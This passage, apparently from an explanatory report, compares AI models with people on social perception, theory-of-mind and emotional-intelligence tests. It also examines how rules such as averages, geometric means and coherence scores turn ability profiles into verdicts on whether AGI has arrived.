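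The instruction is practically the ideal strategy for card sorting, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.86 shows that it can follow that strategy when given it, while 0.14 reflects its default behaviour. An employer who can write the instruction would care about the higher score. For someone who wants to know whether the model adapts without help, the number of tasks it completes by default is a better measure than a score that penalises every extra call.

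Ye's experiment had no human comparison, so neither figure shows whether GPT-5.5 switches better than a person. To find out, evaluators would have to give people the same tools and failure messages, and test them with and without the instruction. People who had to make every call by hand would probably stop using broken tools sooner than GPT-5.5 did, if only to save effort.

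## Measuring social perception

A model can be better than most people at naming the emotion in a written story and much worse at noticing it on a face. Tests of social skill often mix at least four abilities:

| Ability | Example of a test question |
|---|---|
| Perceiving cues in faces, voices and movement | Are the two people in this clip talking to each other? |
| Inferring beliefs and intentions (theory of mind) | Where will this character look for her keys? |
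| Knowing what people usually feel in a described situation | How does an employee feel when an unpleasant boss leaves? |
| Responding well | What should you do when a colleague starts crying? |

Social perception, as defined here, covers the first two. The third is closer to accessible knowledge, because the question already puts the situation into words. The fourth also takes tact and judgement. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a composite for similar reasons. When a coworker jokes about losing his job, one person may know that job loss hurts but miss the strain in his voice. Another may hear the strain and still say the wrong thing.

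### How a false-belief task works

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, such as the story of Sally and Anne. To predict where Sally will look for her marble, a test-taker has to work through several steps:

1. Sally puts the marble in the basket, so she knows it is there.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne moves the marble to the box, and Sally doesn't see it.
4. Sally therefore still believes that the marble is in the basket.
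5. People act on what they believe, so Sally will look in the basket.

Test-takers who don't separate Sally's belief from their own knowledge will answer "the box". Children typically start to answer correctly at about age four. Examiners usually also ask where the marble really is, to check that the test-taker followed the story.

A good test includes a control version in which Sally watches Anne move the marble and so has a true belief. Without this control, someone who always named the first hiding place would get a perfect score. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 stories with both versions and varies which place the story mentions first. In an earlier study with the same stories, people got 83% of the false-belief questions right, so a model doesn't need a perfect score to match them.

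Adding true-belief questions as a control can reverse a ranking. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces scores on a reworded set of theory-of-mind stories. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right and GPT-4o got 38.5%. On the true-belief questions, o1-preview got 36% and GPT-4o got 80.5%. o1-preview may have defaulted to false-belief answers even when the character had seen everything.

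### The dispute over theory of mind in language models

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone training them for it. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not recall the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that recounts the dispute over Kosinski's suggestion.

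Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to the stories. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed altered versions. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also found that models' success was brittle, and took this as a sign that the models relied on shallow shortcuts.

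In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal remarks. But the tests came from earlier publications, so GPT-4 had probably seen many of them in training. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) sums up the common finding of this period, that models responded to what a character could know, but less reliably than people did, and that minor changes to the story led them to wrong answers.

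### Newer models on altered stories

Ullman's altered stories are now public too, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude with reasoning on and off. Every model got full marks on the standard Sally–Anne stories, and only Grok 3 mini made a mistake on harder versions, which ask what one character thinks another believes.

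In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes the label himself. He then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and claimed that the label would override his memory. When asked why, it corrected itself. With reasoning, it got the answer right the first time.

There were two stories that no model fully solved. In one, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is away. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The official answer to both is that Adu will look in the new place, because he can see the flower as soon as he comes in. The models mostly chose the old place, and Claude described the second story as a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning.

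De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving these stories requires picturing the room. The questions may also be flawed. Both stories state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a reader could reasonably answer with what Adu believes as he opens the door. Nobody gave the stories to people, so we don't know how many would choose the official answer.

| Model | All altered questions | Without the two disputed stories |
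|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 50% | 70% |

If most people give the official answer, these models still have a clear weakness; otherwise, Claude with reasoning has no errors left on this small test.

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness across a much wider range of questions. They gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions of 46 types. The best models got over 80% right, and most did very well on emotions, desires and non-literal remarks. But the median score was only about 20% on questions about what another person can perceive. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the models were probably drawn to particular wrong answers, perhaps by describing the scene from the wrong viewpoint. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have lowered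 their scores.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model has a special ability to think about minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internals of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and finds components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond in much the same way to a false belief and to an outdated photograph, which involves no mind. The study leaves open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. But if the same mechanism would work for a photograph, success on the false-belief test about Sally's marble gives less reason to expect success with embarrassment or bluffing.

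### Keeping track of events and acting on beliefs

Researchers have made theory-of-mind tests harder by using longer stories with more characters. This also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model may fail by losing track of who was in the room. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to separate errors in tracking the story from errors in theory of mind. A model translated each story into a list of formal actions, a program worked out the state of the world after each action, and the model then answered the question using that record.

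| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | With the program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's actions at home | 69.4% | 90.9% | 82.5% |
| Several people acting and talking | 58.6% | 88.6% | 93.5% |
| Conversations that some people partly miss | 40.5% | 79.3% | 87.5% |

With the program, the model went from scoring below people on the first test to scoring above them. Yi and colleagues conclude that low scores on these tests mainly reflect poor tracking of events rather than poor reasoning about beliefs. If so, much of the gap between the model and people comes from a difference in raw capacity.

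Their evidence supports this only in part, because the program also records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard, and working that out is already a large part of theory of mind. The program's effect also depended on the type of question. On the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly without help, and the program made almost no difference, but on questions about people's goals the program raised the score from 51.5% to 89.0%.

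Using theory of mind can also be much harder than answering questions about it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models create beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, a model could put the clock there while she watches, send her out and then remove it. For each task, they also wrote a story with the same outcome and asked the models questions about it. The table shows how often models succeeded when at least one belief was false.

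| Model | Answering questions | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 ranks first at creating beliefs, although it ranks last at answering questions. Forty people recruited on Prolific also did the belief-creation task. They did significantly worse than GPT-5, about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Their success rate varied by about two percentage points between settings such as a hotel and a hospital, compared with four for GPT-5.

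The human participants had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, which probably raised their average score. They also used a click-and-drag display, while the models issued commands. Each task could involve several beliefs at once, so planning and memory also affected the scores.

### Emotional intelligence tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025) reports one of the clearest cases of machines outscoring people. Around the start of 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models, including ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests that psychologists use on people. The models averaged 81%, and people in the studies that originally validated the tests averaged 56%.

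The questions describe a situation in words. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso is likely to feel from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Longer questions also describe bodily signs, such as a quickening heartbeat.

Schlegel and colleagues also gave the original tests to new groups of people on Prolific, using short forms of the first two.

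| What the test covers | Six models | People, original studies | People, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| Understanding emotions | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Recognising mixed emotions | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | 81% | 56% | 62% |

The models outscore people in every row, but their percentile depends heavily on the sample. On the first test, the original participants were Australian students, whose scores had a standard deviation of 7 points. A score of 78% is 3.7 standard deviations above their average, higher than almost any of them would get. In the new sample, the standard deviation was 14 points, and the same score falls at about the 74th percentile if the scores follow a normal distribution. The short form may have been easier,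 which would explain part of this change. The scale that Romero and colleagues tried to calibrate to the world population failed for social questions, so it can't provide a reliable percentile either.

These tests mostly measure the third and fourth abilities. The scores show that the models know a great deal about emotions and how to handle them, but not that they can detect an emotion nobody has described. The two workplace tests come from a battery that also has a part on recognising emotions from non-verbal cues, which Schlegel and colleagues left out.

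The two workplace tests may also understate what people know, because they ask people what they would think or do. In one question, a boss criticises you after you finish an important project. Someone who admits they would brood over the unfairness loses points, even if they know it would be healthier to remember the client's praise. A model has no such habits to report, so it can choose the best option. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models outperformed people on questions about how to act, but choosing a good response from a list is easier than producing one when a colleague is upset.

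### Watching people instead of reading about them

The results are very different when models are tested on video. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), from Leyla Isik's group at Johns Hopkins University, compared more than 350 models with people on 250 three-second videos of everyday social actions. At least ten people rated each video on questions such as to what extent the people in it were facing each other, communicating or acting together, and how pleasant the scene was.

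The researchers tested the numbers that each model computes internally from a video, rather than its answers to questions. They used 200 videos to find the formula that best converts those numbers into the average human ratings, then tested the formula on the other 50. Many vision models predicted ratings of the physical scene about as well as possible, given how much people's ratings differed, but did much worse on ratings of actions and social interaction.

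Language models generally predicted the social ratings better, but they worked from one-sentence descriptions instead of the videos. People who had watched the videos wrote these descriptions, with instructions to describe the "actions and interactions". If a description mentions two people talking, a person has already perceived the interaction for the model. Models get the same kind of help in Schlegel and colleagues' tests, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies.

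Most of these models were small or old, such as GPT-2, so the study can't show how well a leading 2026 model understands video. Guo and colleagues' benchmark of photographs and clips is better evidence, and GPT-6 Astra scored far below the annotators on it. Many of the models' errors came from missing a visual cue, which fits the weakness that Garcia and colleagues found.

*A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) used the same kind of short video to collect more than 56,000 judgements of which scene was the odd one out. This method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which social features matter. The study's neural networks aligned with people's judgements to some extent, so vision models capture some social content. But a model could group scenes as people do without being able to identify what someone in them intends.

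Garcia and colleagues' comparison did not test tone of voice, because the models received only images or captions. Tone needs a separate test because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence such as "I'm fine," and a system that first converts speech to text loses that information. Evaluators could give people and models the same sentence as a recording and as a transcript, and measure how much the recording helps each group.

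Tests that use recorded clips leave out the timing and feedback of live conversation. In a conversation, a person who suspects that a friend is upset can ask a question, watch the reaction and revise the guess. Clips don't allow this, so they may understate the ability of people and models that are good at getting others to open up. They may also overstate the ability of a system that interprets social cues correctly but too slowly to keep up with a conversation.

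### Who decides the right answer

What someone in a video feels is often less clear-cut than whether a marble is in a basket or a box. Test designers can treat as correct the answer most raters chose, the answer experts or a theory prescribe, or the person's own report. This choice can determine whether machines or people score higher.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and on every question 70% of people choose the same answer. If the majority answer counts as correct, a system that always predicts it scores 100%, while a person who chooses it 70% of the time scores 70%. The system outscores nearly everyone without perceiving anything that people missed.

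In effect, the test compares individuals with a crowd. If 25 new people voted on each question, their majority would match the official answer about 98% of the time, nearly as often as the system. Scoring the system against a random person's answers instead of the official ones wouldn't remove its advantage. The system would agree with that person 70% of the time, while two random people would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because each sometimes gives the less common answer.

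Averaging ratings, as Garcia and colleagues did, has the same effect. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. One person's ratings then correlate at about 0.67 with the average of ten others, but a system that had learned exactly what the raters have in common would reach about 0.95. So when a model is scored against a consensus, its failure is more informative than its success. Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which every reviewer agreed, so most of GPT-6 Astra's errors were failures to see what nearly everyone saw.

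Schlegel and colleagues' tests take their correct answers from expert judgement and psychological theories, which avoids the advantage models gain when the majority's answer counts as correct. But models have probably read about these sources in training. The score is only as good as the theory behind it, and a model may outscore people because it knows that theory.

Models can also influence the answer key. GPT-5.1 wrote most of *CogToM*'s questions and proposed answers to them, and two trained annotators then answered each question independently. When their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, the team revised or dropped the question. This removes mistakes, but it may also remove questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong, which would raise its score.

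Asking the people being observed what they felt adds a standard that doesn't depend on observers' opinions. Suppose the people in 100 clips report whether they felt nervous or excited, and the majority of observers is right about 75 of them. A system that always predicts the majority's answer scores 75% against these reports. An unusually perceptive observer agrees with the majority on 70 clips, 62 of which the majority got right. She is also right on 17 of the other 30, so she scores 79%. The system outscores her 100% to 70% when answers are marked against the consensus, but she outscores it 79% to 75% when they are marked against the self-reports.

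Self-reports can also be wrong, because people hide feelings, misremember them or use the same word for different states. Someone may also be angry without realizing it. Evaluators can reduce these errors by asking soon after the event and in private, and by choosing questions that have factual answers, as *FriendBench* does with whether two people know each other.

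## Turning an ability profile into a verdict

Suppose a system scores at the 99th percentile for both raw capacity and accessible knowledge, the 60th for switching and the 40th for social perception. Two people who accept all four figures can still disagree about whether the system surpasses people if they combine them differently.

| Combining rule | Result for this system | Does it surpass people? |
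|---|---|---|
| Average of the percentiles | 74.5 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the percentiles | 69.6 | Yes |
| Average of standard scores | 93rd to 99th percentile of people | Yes |
| Minimum | 40 | No |
| Above the median on every ability | Fails on social perception | No |
| 99th percentile on every ability | Fails on switching and social perception | No |
| Dominance over the median person | Ahead on three abilities, behind on one | Undecided |
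| Weights set by a job's demands | Varies with the job | Depends on the job |

Evaluators find the geometric mean by multiplying the four percentiles and taking the fourth root. A person at the median on all four abilities gets 50 from either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, but a very low score lowers the geometric mean more. If the system fell to the 4th percentile for social perception, its arithmetic mean would be 65.5, still above the typical person's, while its geometric mean would drop to 39.

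Dominance compares the system with one person at a time. If the four abilities are unrelated, the system outscores 24% of people on all of them (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.40). If each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 32%. Almost nobody outscores the system on all four, so dominance can't rank the system against most people.

### Why standard scores give a higher result

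A standard score is how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the human average. If scores are normally distributed, the calculation has four steps.

1. Convert the percentiles. The 99th becomes 2.33, the 60th becomes 0.25 and the 40th becomes −0.25.
2. Average them: (2.33 + 2.33 + 0.25 − 0.25) / 4 = 1.16.
3. Work out how much people's own averages vary. For *n* abilities that all correlate at *r*, the standard deviation of the average is √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*). With four abilities, that is 0.50 if they are independent and 0.79 if they correlate at 0.5.
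4. Divide the system's average by that figure. The result is 2.33 if the abilities are independent, which is the 99th percentile of people, and 1.47 if they correlate at 0.5, which is about the 93rd.

The correlation between abilities determines how rare a high average is. When abilities are unrelated, most people's strengths and weaknesses cancel out, so few people average as much as 1.16. More people reach that average when abilities are positively correlated, because someone who is good at one tends to be good at the others.

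Both results are far above 74.5, partly because an average of percentiles is not a percentile. If the abilities are independent, fewer than 5% of people have percentiles that average 74.5 or more, so the system also outscores over 95% of people when they are ranked by average percentile. Standard scores also weight extreme strengths more heavily than percentiles do. The system's lead over the median on knowledge is about five times its deficit on social perception when measured in percentiles, and about nine times when measured in standard deviations.

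This makes standard scores risky for comparing people with machines. A system could be five standard deviations above the human average on capacity and knowledge, average at switching, and two standard deviations below average on social perception. It would read people worse than about 98% of adults, yet its mean score across the four abilities would be 2.0, which is above the 99th percentile even if the abilities correlate at 0.5. Percentiles stop at 100, so they limit how much a superhuman memory can offset weaknesses in other abilities.

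### DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance and generality. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, "emerging" systems perform as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "competent" ones reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" ones the 90th and "virtuoso" ones the 99th. Generality has only two levels, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels instead.

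The newer scheme, by Burnell and colleagues, puts more weight on the weakest ability. A system below the human median on even one of their ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many of them. The highest level requires reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

The invented system belongs to the lowest of these three groups because of its score of 40 for social perception. A system at the 1st percentile on every ability belongs there too, so the levels don't reflect the large difference between the two systems.

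Most people would also fail to reach the middle level, which requires scoring at or above the median on every ability. If each pair of human abilities correlates at 0.5, only one person in five is above the median on all four abilities, and only one in eleven on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. About one person in 6,700 reaches the 99th percentile on all four. Scoring below the median on some ability is normal for a person, so it can't by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

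Measurement error makes a rule based on the minimum score even stricter. Suppose a system's true position is the 55th percentile on all ten abilities, and each estimate has an independent standard error of five points. Each estimate then has an 84% chance of landing above 50, but all ten do so only 18% of the time, so a system that should pass usually fails. Averaging the scores reduces this problem because random errors partly cancel out. Evaluators who use a minimum should therefore report the probability that each ability is truly below the threshold.

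### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* averages scores across ten domains of intelligence based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% is supposed to mean AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
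| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from October 2025. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, so no model released in 2026 has an official score. The 57% total is useful for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, but not for judging the current state of AI.

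The 100% mark describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, not an average taken from people who did the tasks, so the score is also not a percentile. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing AGI benchmarks in general for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, nobody knows what a typical adult would score, though it would probably be below 100%.

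Weighting the ten domains equally gives the four abilities compared here very unequal weights. Switching appears only as "adaptation", which is tested with card sorting and worth 1 point out of 100, so a model that could never switch rules could still score 99%. Theory of mind is worth 2 points, although some other social skills count toward general knowledge and visual processing.

GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, yet Haznitrama and colleagues found that it sorted cards about as well as people. It got full marks for theory of mind, but models that do well on written stories about beliefs can still misread people in photographs. The scores may differ because of the model's settings or the pass mark, but a sub-score worth one or two points is weak evidence about an ability either way.

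The paper warns that its total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with zero for memory storage, yet have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. The paper recommends publishing the profile along with the total, and acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the average lets strong domains hide a complete failure. The alternative is a family of means:

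*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

*s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the domain scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, when *p* = −1. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest domain score. To avoid choosing one value of *p*, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1 and calls this the coherence score.

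| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | The invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 | 74.5 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 72.1 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 | 69.6 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 67.1 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 | 64.7 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 | 69.6 |

The invented system's figures are percentiles and the models' are shares of full marks, so only the changes within each column are meaningful. The invented system loses only ten points between the average and the harmonic mean, but GPT-5 falls from 58% to zero, mainly because it scored zero for memory storage. (Fourati's starting figure of 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the current published total.)

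A zero causes trouble for these formulas. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a single zero would wipe out the geometric mean, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny number. If that number is one millionth of full marks, the geometric mean of GPT-5's published scores is

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.15

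or about 15%. If the replacement is 1% of full marks instead, the result is about 39%. The coherence score also rises, from 24% to roughly 36%. GPT-5's abilities are the same in both calculations, and no test could distinguish one millionth of full marks from 1% without a very large number of questions.

The zero in memory storage also determines which improvements most affect the geometric mean. With the smaller replacement for that zero, GPT-5's geometric mean would be only 25% even if it had perfect scores in the other nine domains. Raising its memory storage score to 30% instead, which Fourati also simulates, would increase its geometric mean from 15% to 54%, but its average only from 57% to 60%. A harness that lets the model keep files between sessions might achieve much of that increase if evaluators counted notes as memory. That scoring decision could therefore change the geometric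 mean more than any improvement in the other nine domains.

The same choice arises within each domain. GPT-5's 70% in reasoning is an average of five sub-scores. With a geometric mean, Fourati gets 19% if the sub-scores keep their weights and 5% if they count equally. Auditory processing falls from 60% to nearly zero. Fourati concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. But some of these drops come from a zero on a sub-score worth a single point, so they may exaggerate the weakness as much as the average hides it.

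As outside support for GPT-5's coherence score of 24%, Fourati notes that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because the coherence score and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things. GPT-6.2 later scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but that does not show that its memory, hearing and speed were all close to the human standard.

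Evaluators can still use the family of means to show how much a verdict depends on the rule. If a system stays above people for every reasonable value of *p*, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the verdict changes, they can report the value of *p* at which it changes and the weakness that causes the change.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest component limits its power. It calls AI systems' workarounds for weak abilities "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge context window, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. The paper argues that these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, since rereading takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to tasks that take weeks.

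People also work around their weaknesses, with diaries, glasses and calculators, and we don't usually call their competence an illusion. A workaround is a problem only where it fails. An assistant that rereads its notes may be fine for a week-long project but useless for one that lasts a year. Evaluators can learn more by testing it on longer projects than by applying a general penalty for uneven profiles.

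A strict rule also treats every zero alike. Imagine two people with full marks in nine of ten domains. One has been deaf from birth and scores zero for auditory processing, and the other has profound amnesia and scores zero for memory storage. Both average 90%, and both have a geometric mean of 25% if one millionth replaces the zero. Yet deaf people do most kinds of work, while a person with profound amnesia usually needs constant support. Neither mean distinguishes the two cases, because neither accounts for which abilities other activities depend on.

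Whether strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another depends on the task. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each case. Careful planning can compensate for a tendency to forget future commitments, but excellent spatial reasoning can't compensate for never having learned how to operate a car.

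The way a task combines abilities can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a task has four independent steps, one for each ability, and a system completes them with probabilities of 95%, 95%, 80% and 30%, an average of 75%. If every step has to succeed, the system finishes the task only 22% of the time. If any one step is enough, it succeeds 99.97% of the time.

Evaluators could measure the abilities of many systems and people, give them all the same real jobs, and see whether average or minimum ability better predicts who succeeds. Prunty and colleagues used a rule between the two when they estimated models' abilities, because it best recovered the known profiles of simulated agents. They left for future work whether real tasks follow that rule. Until someone tests this, the claim that general intelligence requires balanced abilities remains a plausible assumption.

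### Matching a profile to a job

An employer doesn't need a verdict on intelligence in general. Suppose the invented system and a person at the 70th percentile on all four abilities compete for two jobs.

| | Patent researcher | Hospital receptionist |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of raw capacity | 30% | 10% |
| Weight of knowledge | 50% | 10% |
| Weight of switching | 15% | 20% |
| Weight of social perception | 5% | 60% |
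| System's weighted average | 90 | 56 |
| Person's weighted average | 70 | 70 |

The system is the better candidate for the first job, and the person is better for the second. Weighted geometric means, which give the system 88 for the first job and 52 for the second, lead to the same choices. If the hospital also required at least the 50th percentile for social perception, it would reject the system regardless of its other scores.

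Prunty and colleagues obtained such weights from 410 employees in six fields, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, then distributed 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. The researchers estimated the abilities of six AI models from 19,535 existing test questions that language models had rated for difficulty. They then combined the abilities and weights with a geometric mean.

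Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, including coding, checking and building rapport, partly because the employees gave high weights to planning, language and several kinds of memory for almost every activity. When the researchers varied *p* widely, the top model changed only for administration, and only under the most lenient rule. The choice of rule matters less when the candidates have similarly shaped profiles and one is stronger overall. All six candidates were language models from Google or OpenAI. The profiles of models and people differ much more in shape, so a comparison between them would probably depend more on the rule.

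The method measures how important an ability is but not how much of it the job requires, which would matter in such a comparison. Workers tend to overlook what everyone around them can do, so they seldom chose object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. This was the models' weakest ability on average. A serious weakness therefore has almost no effect on the score, and a high score can't guarantee that a model meets the job's minimum requirements.

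Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using their scores to choose what to try out, not to predict success. They want to rate the difficulty of the work on the same scale as the abilities. Even then, the ratings would describe how people do the work. A programmer may need to plan carefully for a task that a model completes by recognising a familiar pattern, and a model with good tools may not need an ability that a person needs.

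The study also has no human profiles, no separate score for switching and almost no tests with pictures or sound. Social cognition was among the models' strongest abilities, but the study tested it only with written questions. The hospital in the example would need to know how well a model notices that a patient at the desk is frightened, which written questions don't measure.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

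In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. They concluded that, "by reasonable standards", some artificial systems "are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). According to *Turing cycles*, a reply from the same month, their argument is that AI can do many of the clever things people do and that the best systems are not confined to one kind of problem.

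*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which can differ. A system that handles almost any topic at the level of a mediocre student is general, but it doesn't match people at everything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, similarly separates a system's generality from its intelligence. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should learn better from far less reading.

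Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that we don't, because AI is still worse than almost all people at some things, such as running a project for more than a few days, navigating by sight, dealing with someone who is trying to cheat it, and learning from long experience. Todd was writing about models such as GPT-5.4, so evaluators would need to retest these examples on newer ones. Such a list can become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within 2026.

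Todd's standard is easier to defend than a requirement to reach the median on everything, which most people would fail. Suppose a generally intelligent system must reach at least the 5th percentile on every ability. If there were ten unrelated abilities, 60% of people would pass, and more would pass if the abilities were correlated. The invented system passes easily. GPT-6 Astra's doubtful ability is social perception, where it scored far below the human annotators in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. It probably fails there, but confirming that would require individual people's scores.

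The dispute intensified again when OpenAI released that model in September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition, test or threshold. The society found no generally accepted test, so it compared the model's results with many proposals.

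Those results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The figures don't form an ability profile, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and the list gives no human percentiles. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage use another combining rule in their proposed test, which sets ten very different tasks. They would accept success on any eight as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail any two tasks completely and still pass.

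AGI Society also points out that a claim about one system needs evidence from that system. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and GPT-6 Astra only formalised and checked it. Combining the best results of several models into one profile would credit a single system with what several systems achieved.

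*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks against several kinds of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's 2023 levels, the psychometric approach of *A Definition of AGI*, and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

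The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, and one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. At least one verdict may now need revision. For the efficiency of learning, Aguilera Briones relied on the best 2025 contest entry's score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best 2026 entry scored 91.25%. New results can change the answer under a given definition but can't determine which definition to use.

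The choice once had financial consequences because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause that depended on AGI. *A Definition of AGI* cites a report that the companies had considered defining it as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. That definition would measure commercial success, which a narrow product such as the iPhone can also achieve. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays Brockman's statement that the term no longer has any contractual effect and is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI can therefore say that AGI has arrived without having to agree with Microsoft on how to measure it.

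## Forecasting when machines will surpass people

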